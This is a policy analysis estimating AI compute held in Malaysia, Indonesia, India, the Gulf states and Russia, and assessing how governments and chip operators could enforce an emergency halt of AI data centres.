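Most of Malaysia's known AI compute is in Johor, the state next to Singapore. According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), one campus there holds an estimated 584,000 H100e, about 40% as much as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. More than half of that figure is a projection, since four of the ten buildings were unfinished in April and Epoch AI assumed that completing and filling them would take six months. The evidence for the other six is better because their owner, DayOne, had reported 390 MW in service across its Johor sites by the end of January.

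A national total is harder to establish. ChinaTalk places 94% of tracked overseas compute with likely Chinese tenants at three sites in Johor. Most of the other 6% is at Oracle's site in Indonesia, which has 84,000 H100e. If the 6% and 84,000 figures are right, the three Johor sites hold at least 1.3 million H100e.

An estimate of 1.3 million H100e for Malaysia is probably too high. At Nusajaya's ratio of compute to power, that much compute would need more than 1,000 MW, while TechNode Global puts all of Johor's data centers, including those not used for AI, at around 897 MW. Industry estimates reported by The Straits Times put the whole country at 1,400 MW. A national total of about 1 million H100e, with a range of 0.6 to 1.3 million, fits these figures better.

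Malaysia has approved far more data-center capacity than it has built. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, counts 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of 23.5 GW, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* describes these as approved projects, some of which are still under construction. If 1.4 GW is running, that is 6% of the approved total.

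Foreign companies own much of the data center capacity operating in Malaysia. The Edge Singapore described Singapore-based DayOne in 2025 as the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS Holdings. Epoch AI doesn't know who owns the chips at Nusajaya. Baxtel's *Malaysia Data Center Market*, a commercial directory, lists 292 MW in operation for Bridge Data Centres and 100 MW for Google. Alibaba's cloud business runs six data centers in Malaysia, the newest of which opened on November 19, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026).

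Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, says the big cloud companies in the country are mostly Western and use their capacity mainly for themselves. That may be true, but the largest AI sites belong to companies that rent out data-center space, such as DayOne. Industry estimates suggest that about half of the 1.4 GW serves the Chinese market.

### Malaysia's powers over its data centers

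Malaysia does not require a license to import AI chips. Its July 2025 permit rule applies to high-performance US chips that leave the country or pass through it, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. During a halt, the rule could help keep owners from shipping idle chips elsewhere, but it does not cover chips that stay in their racks.

The government would need broader powers for an actual shutdown. Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 lets it suspend a licensed company's services or take control of network facilities in a public emergency. Lawyers could argue about whether these powers cover a tenant's AI servers. In a crisis, officials would more likely tell the power company to disconnect the site, and they would send police to make sure the backup generators were off.

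They would also need to know which sites to visit. The government plans to make data centers declare their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The GPU declarations would cover only chips under US export controls, so the register would leave out Huawei's chips. The digital ministry expects to bring a separate data center bill to parliament in 2027.

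Malaysia's government has been wary of endorsing Huawei's chips. In May 2025 a deputy communications minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend AI units by 2026, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The week before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate its export rules. A private company could still install them, and the planned register would not record the installation.

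Within two days of the US license requirement of November 2026, Johari told data center operators to comply. A week later Amir said "We will comply" in a television interview, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. But on December 1 Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked Washington for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. The government had agreed in principle almost at once, but two weeks later it still lacked the information to enforce the rule. In an emergency halt, such a delay in enforcement would matter more than any reluctance to comply.

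### Indonesia

Indonesia has much less compute, and an American company owns most of what analysts have identified. Oracle runs an estimated 84,000 H100e on Batam, an island 20 km from Singapore, in buildings leased from DayOne. This is one of Epoch AI's better-supported estimates outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) cites a DayOne video that gave the site's power as 72 MW and showed cooling fans running on all three buildings.

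Indonesia's data centers total more than 300 MW, according to TechNode Global. If they all ran the same chips as Oracle's site, 300 MW would support about 350,000 H100e. Most of them serve ordinary websites and business software, so the country's actual AI compute is probably much lower.

Batam could soon hold several times as much. DayOne has agreed to buy about 450 MW for a second campus on the island, phased in over 2026 and 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Batam powers ahead as Southeast Asia’s emerging hyperscale data center hub* (2026). After accounting for cooling, that would power about 400,000 H100e. The Nvidia-backed Australian company Firmus is building a 360 MW site there, according to The Next Web's *Southeast Asia is planning four times the data centre capacity it runs*.

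The United States and China both have ties to the Batam cluster. Oracle and the chips are American, while the landlord has Chinese roots and its largest customer is ByteDance, as Free Malaysia Today's *Oracle to move ahead with cloud services plan in Indonesia* (2025) reports. The Indonesian government responded mildly to the US rule. It said it was reviewing the measure and was open to "technical dialogue", according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*.

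The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling, is a less encouraging example of Indonesian cooperation. Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary works out of the office of one local operator, MettaDC, and rents space from another, PT HDC. According to The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, a senior official said that police had searched the subsidiary's premises at the FBI's request and found still-packaged server racks but no GPUs. But according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment*, the police said they had received the request but had not yet searched anything. The US request about specific chips therefore either took months to carry out or had not led to a search.

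Indonesian officials have legal powers to stop a data center. A 2019 government regulation on electronic systems allows them to suspend a service or block access to it as a penalty for breaking the rules, though it was not written for AI emergencies. Local leaders have powers too. In September 2026 the governor of West Java ordered the Singaporean company BDx to stop building a 640 MW AI campus because it lacked permits. It was unclear afterwards whether work had stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian governor orders halt on data-centre project by Singapore’s BDx*, and an emergency order would likewise need someone at the site to check whether the company had complied.

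### India

The IndiaAI Mission, a government program with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (over $1 billion), had more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. That is 45,000 H100e if the GPUs perform like H100s on average, or about 110,000 if they are all Nvidia Blackwells. In early 2026 the program's head expected it to have 100,000 GPUs by the end of the year.

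The program is mostly a subsidy. Private companies buy and run the chips, and the government gives Indian start-ups and researchers a discount for using them, according to The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end*. The government also plans to own a smaller number of chips for its own work. By August it had approved 9.3 million subsidized GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 45,000 GPUs busy for about nine days. Much of the capacity must therefore be idle or serving commercial customers. The 14 companies that won the government's tenders are likely to offer some of it to foreign firms, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

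A halt would therefore require the Indian government to reach many private operators. One of them, Yotta, is building a cloud service with more than 20,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips at campuses near Mumbai and Delhi, according to ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA для ускорения развития ИИ*. Those chips are equivalent to about 50,000 H100e, and the government's count may already include some of them.

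The IndiaAI chips are only part of India's total. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud services that run AI in India, and they don't publish how many AI chips they keep there. Companies are planning much larger projects. In 2025 Reliance, India's largest private conglomerate, announced gigawatt-scale AI data centers at Jamnagar in Gujarat, and Google announced a $15 billion AI hub at Visakhapatnam on the east coast.

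Planned data centers can take a long time to open in India. In *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of where AI data centers are most profitable, the slowest example is a 100 MW site in Mumbai that the American company Colt opened six years after buying the land. By comparison, OpenAI had the first 147 MW of its Texas site running in thirteen months.

India's Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the government suspend telecom services or take over a network in a public emergency, and Indian authorities often use such powers to cut off mobile internet during unrest. Disconnecting a data center would keep users from reaching a dangerous model there, but it would not stop a training run inside the building, because the run needs only electricity and no outside connection.

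| Country | Estimated AI compute now (H100e) | Who controls the chips | What could come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | About 1 million (0.6–1.3 million) | Mostly unnamed tenants; also US and Chinese cloud companies | 23,500 MW of approved data centers, including those already running |
| Indonesia | 84,000 at one site; below 350,000 in total | Mainly Oracle | 450 MW for DayOne and 360 MW for Firmus on Batam |
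| India | 45,000–110,000 in the IndiaAI Mission, plus an unknown amount in US clouds | Private Indian operators; Amazon, Microsoft and Google | A target of 100,000 IndiaAI GPUs; gigawatt-scale private sites |

### Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The US rule from November also named Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These three countries probably add little to the total, though nobody has published a good count of the AI chips in any of them.

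Singapore has about 1.6 GW of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, but most predate the AI boom. Nvidia reported 22% of its revenue there, yet only about 1% of the chips are in use in the country, and the rest went elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says his government knows exactly how the chips in Singapore are deployed and can help US officials check, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. If that is true, Singapore could find the machines covered by a halt far faster than Malaysia could.

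Thailand matters because at least one cluster there was good enough for frontier training. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation notes in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the White House says the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand. He calls Brazil the outlier on the list and suspects that Washington worries about Brazil's loose rules on disclosing who runs a company. Such rules would also slow down a halt.

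### When a host and a foreign operator get conflicting orders

If the US government ordered Oracle to stop its machines on Batam and the Indonesian government wanted them to keep running, Oracle could lock out its customers and shut down the servers from the United States, probably within an hour or two. The Indonesian government could surround the building with police and order the local staff to turn everything back on. But the staff might not have the passwords or the management software, and Oracle's customers may have encrypted their data. Indonesian engineers could eventually wipe the servers and install their own system. Oracle's lockout would probably hold through a halt of a few days, but the Indonesian government might have the chips working again within weeks.

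India has already had a smaller dispute of this kind. In July 2025, days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft cut off the company's email and other cloud services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft, under pressure within India, restored the services about a week later. The Indian government would probably step in much sooner if an American order shut down AI that the country's hospitals or banks relied on.

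The opposite conflict would be simpler to resolve. If the Indonesian government wanted the machines off and Oracle refused, officials could cut the power. Backup generators would keep the machines running only until someone entered the site and shut them down.

Any one of the parties that keep a data center running can stop it, so a site that involves several foreign companies is often easier to stop than a site with one owner. For instance, OpenAI has agreed to rent capacity from Firmus at two planned data centers in Malaysia (Gonzales 2026, *OpenAI Expands in Malaysia*). An American order to OpenAI, an Australian order to Firmus or a Malaysian order to cut the power could each stop OpenAI's models there.

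The United States may have no such switch at Nusajaya. If ByteDance or another Chinese company controls the chips, Beijing could tell it to keep them running. To shut them down, either Malaysia would have to act or DayOne would have to turn off its tenant's power, perhaps at Singapore's request. A halt that depended only on American companies would probably miss most of the AI compute in Johor.

US policy could change how many foreign sites have an American operator. The November rule exempts companies with US headquarters, so they may end up owning more of Malaysia's future chips. But President Trump has threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026). If these companies moved planned sites to the United States, a halt would cover those chips directly. If Chinese or local companies took over the sites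 they left, Washington would have less influence there.

### Would non-aligned hosts refuse?

All three countries depend on American chips. India's IT ministry has noted that GPUs come mainly from one country, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. In late November 2026 Nvidia reportedly stopped server makers from shipping AI systems to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand while it worked out how to comply with the new rule. Bankers then stopped extending credit for the cluster that Aolani Cloud planned for ByteDance, with about $500 million at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

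None of this switched off chips that were already installed, and a Thai vice minister expected existing AI facilities to be less affected than new ones, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. A supply cutoff takes months to have an effect, but the threat of one can influence a government within hours, because ministers know how it would affect their next data center.

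Agreeing to a short halt would also cost little, at least for Malaysia's economy as a whole. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower if the US rule disrupted data centers for six months and delayed a quarter of construction. A one-week halt would cost about a twenty-sixth of that, or less than 0.01 percentage points. This figure excludes the harm to any hospital or business that lost a service it needed. That harm would depend on whether the order covered all AI or only certain models.

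Malaysia's leaders have reasons to avoid appearing to act on Washington's behalf. China is one of the country's largest investors, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has tried to balance relations with China and the United States. When the United States questioned Malaysia's role in the chip trade in early 2025, he answered that Malaysia did not violate United Nations trade sanctions, according to BenarNews' *Malaysia challenges US suspicions about country as hub for banned AI chips*. A halt order backed by both Washington and Beijing would be much easier for him to carry out than one backed only by Washington. The same is probably true of Indonesia.

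India is harder to predict. It has avoided formal alliances since independence, and it kept buying Russian oil after 2022 despite Western objections. But in 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, and under a trade framework, India and the United States have promised to trade more AI chips. The Indian government wants the country to become the "inferencing capital for the world", so pausing training would be a much smaller concession than halting models already in use. Some Indian models are also designed to run without an internet connection. One of them, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters, so it could run on a single server, which New Delhi might struggle to find.

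India, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Malaysia did not sign. The signatories promised to cooperate on safety but did not commit to stopping any AI system. Malaysia's promises to comply in November 2026 were about buying chips, so they are only weak evidence of how it would respond to a request to switch chips off.

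Washington could make Malaysia's agreement to a halt more useful by providing the list of chip buyers that Johari requested. Nvidia's sales records would be incomplete, since chips can be resold, but Malaysian officials could use them as a starting point for finding the chips. Singapore's government says it already has this information about its own data centers. Malaysia would also need to decide in advance which official could order a site's power cut, and to test that the order works at a large site such as Nusajaya.

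## Sovereign AI data centers in the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, the biggest buyers of AI chips include companies that the ruling families control. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls the Emirati AI company G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Its Saudi counterpart, HUMAIN, belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

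Both companies are building sovereign compute, meaning AI data centers that a government funds or directs so that the country does not depend on foreign providers. That independence is limited so far, because the chips are American and American companies are due to operate the largest site. Either Gulf government could probably have its own company's chips switched off within hours, but it is much less clear whether the US government could do so without that government's cooperation.

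### What is running and what is only planned

The region's largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 GW. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. In June 2026, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* reported that the first phase was expected to be completed in the third quarter. In October, the first 200 MW were only "almost finished", according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

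| Country | Running | Licensed | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | American and Emirati cloud sites, mostly for ordinary computing; first 200 MW of Stargate UAE nearly finished in October | Chips without individual licenses for the government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight US companies | 1 GW at Stargate UAE, as part of a 5 GW campus |
| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN's cloud, with Nvidia and AMD chips in unpublished numbers | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips, possibly shared with G42 | 3 GW for HUMAIN by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034 |
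| Qatar | A small data center sector, mostly for ordinary computing | Not covered by either of the approvals above | AI infrastructure from Qai, a state company founded in December 2025 |

Nobody has published a count of the AI chips running in the Gulf, but electricity use gives an upper limit for the UAE. All data centers in the UAE together used about 3 TWh in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). That is an average of 340 MW, enough to run about 340,000 H100e, after allowing for cooling, if the data centers had held only Nvidia's newest chips.

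The six Gulf monarchies had about 1 GW of data centers built or under construction at the end of 2024, mainly for conventional cloud computing, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026). The UAE and Saudi Arabia each had about 40% of this capacity, and Qatar had 10%. The Gulf therefore probably has at most a few hundred thousand H100 equivalents of AI compute running, or 1% of the world's stock of around 40 million.

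The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could double that. According to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*, TrendForce estimates that a server rack with 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kW, so 200 MW would run about 100,000 chips. Those chips would add 260,000 H100e, or about 200,000 if the 200 MW also has to power the cooling.

HUMAIN has working data centers, but it is far from its targets. In September it launched a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips, and it also runs AMD's MI355X chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. A month later it announced another 84 MW of Nvidia systems. About 6,000 B300s, equivalent to roughly 15,000 H100s, were due to start arriving by the end of 2026. Deliveries of 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips were due to start in mid-2027, but they still depend on final agreements.

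HUMAIN aims for 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The 84 MW would be 5% of that. Its planned campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, will add little in 2027, because only 100 MW is under construction and the first part opens in the last quarter, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. Other suppliers could fill some of the gap, but HUMAIN will probably miss the target by a wide margin.

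Much of the Gulf's capacity is planned but not yet built, so rankings that count planned clusters along with working ones overstate the Gulf's capacity more than that of most other places. If completed, Stargate UAE would hold about 1.3 million H100e, more than the estimate for all of Malaysia today, and would use almost three times as much electricity as all the UAE's data centers did in 2025.

### The approval for 35,000 chips

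In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized exports of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and HUMAIN. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says the approval "enables both companies to purchase up to 35,000" chips, which could mean 35,000 each or in total. The institute also refers to "the initial sale of 35,000 chips", which suggests a shared total but doesn't confirm it.

A GB300 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second by Nvidia's specification, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so each GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The table shows the result for both readings.

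| Reading | Chips | H100e | Share of world stock, end of 2025 (20 million) | Share of world stock, autumn 2026 (about 40 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 in total | 35,000 | 88,000 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 35,000 for each company | 70,000 | 177,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% |

On the lower interpretation, the approval covers slightly more compute than Huawei's campus at Horinger. All 35,000 chips would need about 70 MW, roughly a third of the first 200 MW at Stargate UAE.

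The approval mattered more as a precedent. In May 2025 the two governments had reached a preliminary deal to let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, or about 1.3 million H100e if they were all GB300s. G42 would get 20% of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest.

In July 2026 BIS went further and let approved buyers in the UAE receive AI chips without individual licenses. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) sets no limit on the number of chips. It names Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries as eligible. Emirati government agencies also qualify, but state-owned corporations do not qualify automatically. The rule does not extend this treatment to Saudi Arabia, so HUMAIN still depends on approvals like the one from November 2025.

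### Which conditions could stop a running site

The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approval depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It did not say what these were, and in January 2026 the Middle East Institute was still urging it to publish them. Reports on where the chips are would save a coalition days of searching in an emergency, but the requirements would not help it shut the chips down unless the unpublished terms include a shutdown clause.

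Reuters reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to watch for diversion. The exemption in the July rule covers transfers within the UAE as well as imports, but only if every end user of the chips is on the approved list, so G42 could not use it to pass chips to an unapproved company in Dubai. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds limits on Chinese tenants. If G42 broke any of these conditions, it could lose its next shipments, but the chips already installed would keep working.

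The US government has much more direct power over a data center when an American company operates it. If OpenAI and Oracle run the servers at Stargate UAE, the US government could probably keep those servers off for a few days even if the Emirati government objected. It could probably do the same at Oracle's site in Indonesia.

An American customer would be less able to enforce a halt at a data center than an American operator. HUMAIN has set aside 50 MW of its next-generation chips for an unnamed US client. That client could stop its own jobs and delete its models during a halt, but HUMAIN might still control the servers and could let someone else use them.

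| Condition | Power over running chips | Power over future deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Security and reporting rules | None known, but reports help to locate chips | Washington can end approvals after a breach |
| American operator | Washington can order the operator to shut down | Washington can restrict the operator's exports |
| Capacity reserved for US customers | Customers can stop their own work | Customers can cancel orders |
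| Limits on Chinese access | None, apart from the operator's own power to lock users out | Washington can end approvals after a breach |
| Expiry of G42's exemption | None | G42 needs a new approval or individual licenses |

The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*. If G42 became a US company, a US shutdown order would have a firmer legal basis, but G42's buildings would still be in the UAE and Sheikh Tahnoun might still control the company.

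### How the war with Iran changed the plans

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters.

In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and mapped its location, which had not been public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the site, which is close to an air base that hosts US troops. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

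The UAE has responded by rethinking the 5 GW campus. Four people told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country. Officials are considering air defenses, underground buildings, and extra backup power and cooling. They may put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead near the air base with some added protection. G42 says work on the campus is progressing as planned.

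These changes matter a great deal if the UAE refuses to join a halt, because the measures that protect a data center from Iranian drones also make it harder for anyone else to disable from outside. Satellite analysts would find it harder to tell whether an underground site was running, and extra generators would keep a site going for longer after a power cut. If the UAE joins, the changes hardly matter, because its government would know where every site was and could send someone to each.

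The war does not seem to have stopped investment in electricity. In 2026 Emirati state-backed companies finished financing a $6.1 billion project that will use solar panels and batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock, and they are building a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centers. In The National, Andrea Zanon, an investment adviser, argues that the UAE's main advantage is that state-backed entities plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. The same arrangement would make a halt easier to enforce, since the government could cut power to a site without having to persuade a private utility. Dispersing data centers raises costs, because each new site needs its own grid connection.

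It is harder to tell how much the war has reduced investment in the data centers themselves. A month before the war, the estimated cost of Stargate UAE had already risen by half, to more than $30 billion (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). HUMAIN wants to rely less on money from its shareholders and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a data center fund, though none of the reports connects this to the war. Saudi Arabia did postpone its main investment conference in October, after an attack by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed Yemeni group, killed at least 13 people at Riyadh's airport.

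Gulf governments can still afford to build AI data centers. Alexander points out that their sovereign wealth funds manage over $5 trillion and earn substantial cash each year even when state budgets are weak. Higher oil prices could leave some of these states better off. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, writes that regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion in November, as OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi.

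The war has also brought the UAE closer to Washington. BIS justified the July rule partly by citing the UAE's "key role" in the US campaign against Iran (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). An OpenAI executive told the Emirati state news agency that the company's partnership with the UAE rested on nearly three years of cooperation (WAM, *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). HUMAIN has a wider range of partners, including Microsoft, AMD, Qualcomm and the French developer Mistral, and its first foreign customer at Oxagon is the Dutch cloud company Nebius. All of these companies are Western. But Iran hit data centers run by an American company, so Gulf governments now have a security reason to want some that are not American.

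### An extension of American compute, or a separate decision

One view is that Gulf data centers are in effect American compute on foreign soil. The Middle East Institute expects them to stay "anchored to the American technology stack" as they grow. Under the 2025 deal, four-fifths of the UAE's chips would go to American companies, which have to obey US orders. The UAE also relies on American military support while Iran threatens its data centers. In an emergency, that reliance would probably influence its leaders more than the threat of losing chips they don't expect until the following year.

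But the United States also depends on the UAE. It wants the UAE's help against Iran and Gulf money for its own AI industry, including the American Stargate data centers in which the UAE agreed to invest. A president might therefore hesitate to punish the UAE for keeping its servers on during a halt of a few days.

State ownership also gives governments with their own interests control over the chips that American companies don't control. If the UAE imported all 500,000 chips allowed in a year and they were GB300s, G42's fifth would be about 250,000 H100e, three times the compute at Horinger. Those chips would probably keep running during a halt unless the Emirati government agreed to stop them. Most of HUMAIN's existing cloud would probably also keep running without the Saudi government's agreement, since HUMAIN runs it.

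The UAE's ties to China are another reason to doubt that it would join a halt. Washington had restricted sales of advanced technology to the UAE because of those ties, and critics of the 2025 deal feared that Chinese companies would obtain the chips or rent them remotely. The UAE has since promised to cut its AI ties with China. This makes it less likely that a Chinese company would be using Emirati chips when a halt begins, but it is only indirect evidence of how the UAE would respond to a halt order.

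Cost seems a weaker reason to refuse a halt, at least a short one. If the owners of Stargate UAE write off its $30 billion cost over five years, an idle week costs them about $115 million, which Gulf governments could easily cover. Lost services could hurt more. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the completed cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. By approving an order to stop inference, the government might then shut down some of its own operations. Both countries also hope to sell computing power abroad, and foreign customers may not want to depend on a data center that Washington can turn off.

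Gulf officials' public statements give little indication of whether their governments would join a halt. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, described Stargate UAE as something "no one has the audacity to dream of" and praised the country for exporting its models to states that cannot build their own, according to Cabral. A government with those aims would probably resist a pause of several years but might accept one of a week. Saudi Arabia and the UAE signed the Bletchley Declaration, though Qatar did not, and the declaration does not commit its signatories to a halt.

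In its planning, a coalition could reasonably count sites with American operators as covered by a halt, and count the chips that G42 and HUMAIN run themselves only if their governments agree. The US government has a chance to get that agreement in writing before April 2027. If G42 applies to renew its exemption, BIS will judge the application case by case on national security grounds, so BIS could ask the company to accept and rehearse emergency shutdown orders.

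## Russia and other sanctioned states

Russia probably has about 20,000 H100e of AI compute, or around 0.05% of the world's stock. That is a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger. The evidence supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6,000 to 60,000 H100e. US and EU sanctions bar sales of advanced chips to Russia, which makes no comparable chips.

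### Counting Russia's chips

Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, trains its models on three supercomputers. Chervonenkis has 1,592 Nvidia A100s and Lyapunov has 1,096, according to Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026). Galushkin has 1,088, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*. An A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100, so the three machines together equal about 1,200 H100e.

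Yandex owns three of Russia's six largest supercomputers, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*. Two others belong to Sberbank, the state-owned bank that develops the GigaChat model, and one belongs to the telecom company MTS. Even if the Sberbank and MTS machines each matched Chervonenkis, Yandex's fastest, all six together would hold less than 2,700 H100e.

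Lists of supercomputers miss many AI chips because owners don't have to submit their machines. The Russian IT company T1 tried to count the rest, and in March 2026 it reported the equivalent of more than 10,000 A100s in commercial data centers and about 8,000 on companies' own premises, according to CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026). That total, about 5,700 H100e, is probably too low, since one Indian company shipped more than that to Russia in 2024.

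Spending gives an upper limit on how many chips Russian buyers got in 2024 and 2025. T1 puts the Russian market for AI accelerators at 52 billion rubles in 2024 and 63 billion in 2025, about $1.5 billion in total at 76 rubles to the dollar. At the average price of the Indian servers, $260,000 for eight chips, that would buy 47,000 H100s. Russian buyers probably got fewer, because middlemen add margins and some of the money went on weaker cards. The server maker Fplus also estimates that the 2025 market for AI servers was only 30 to 40 billion rubles, according to CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026).

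| Evidence | H100e | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex's three supercomputers | 1,200 | Drones may have destroyed some of them |
| Russia's six largest supercomputers | Under 2,700 | Owners need not list their machines |
| T1's national count | 5,700 | Lower than the Indian shipments alone |
| Servers from India, April–August 2024 | 8,000–9,000 | Some may have left Russia again |
| All spending in 2024 and 2025 | Up to 47,000 | Ignores markups and weaker cards |

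The estimate of 20,000 H100e starts with T1's count and the Indian servers, which total about 14,000 if T1 missed those servers. If Fplus is right about 2025 and buyers paid twice the Indian price, purchases that year would add another 7,000, though T1 may have counted some of them. The low end of 6,000 requires that T1 missed very little and that most of the Indian servers left Russia or never went into service. The high end is the spending limit plus about 10,000 H100e for purchases in 2026, when server prices were much higher.

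Comparing countries by data-center power capacity would greatly exaggerate Russia's AI compute. Russia's data centers have a total capacity of 1.8 GW, compared with 50.4 GW in the United States, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*. That is almost 4% of US capacity, but Russia has less than 0.1% as much AI compute. Twenty thousand H100s would draw about 26 MW, so nearly all of the 1.8 GW must serve ordinary computing.

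### The drone strikes of October 2026

Between October 8 and 18, Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centers, a Sberbank data center, and another that serves the social network VKontakte, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. Two of the Yandex sites housed the company's supercomputers. After the first strike, Yandex said it could not confirm whether the equipment there could be repaired, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). Yandex has not disclosed what happened to the supercomputers.

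Losing all three Yandex clusters would remove only about 1,200 H100e, or 6% of Russia's estimated total, though Yandex may have had other AI chips at the same sites. The loss would matter more for training, because these are the largest Russian training clusters whose size is public. Chervonenkis alone, at about 500 H100e, could have reached the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in a little over three weeks.

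The attacks also show how hard it is to stop a service by destroying buildings. Yandex restored most of its key cloud services within days by moving them to other data centers, and the operator of a dangerous model could do the same.

### How chips reach Russia under sanctions

Yandex bought its A100s before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and has not been able to upgrade the machines since. Chervonenkis was the 19th fastest supercomputer in the world in 2021 and would now rank about 101st, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

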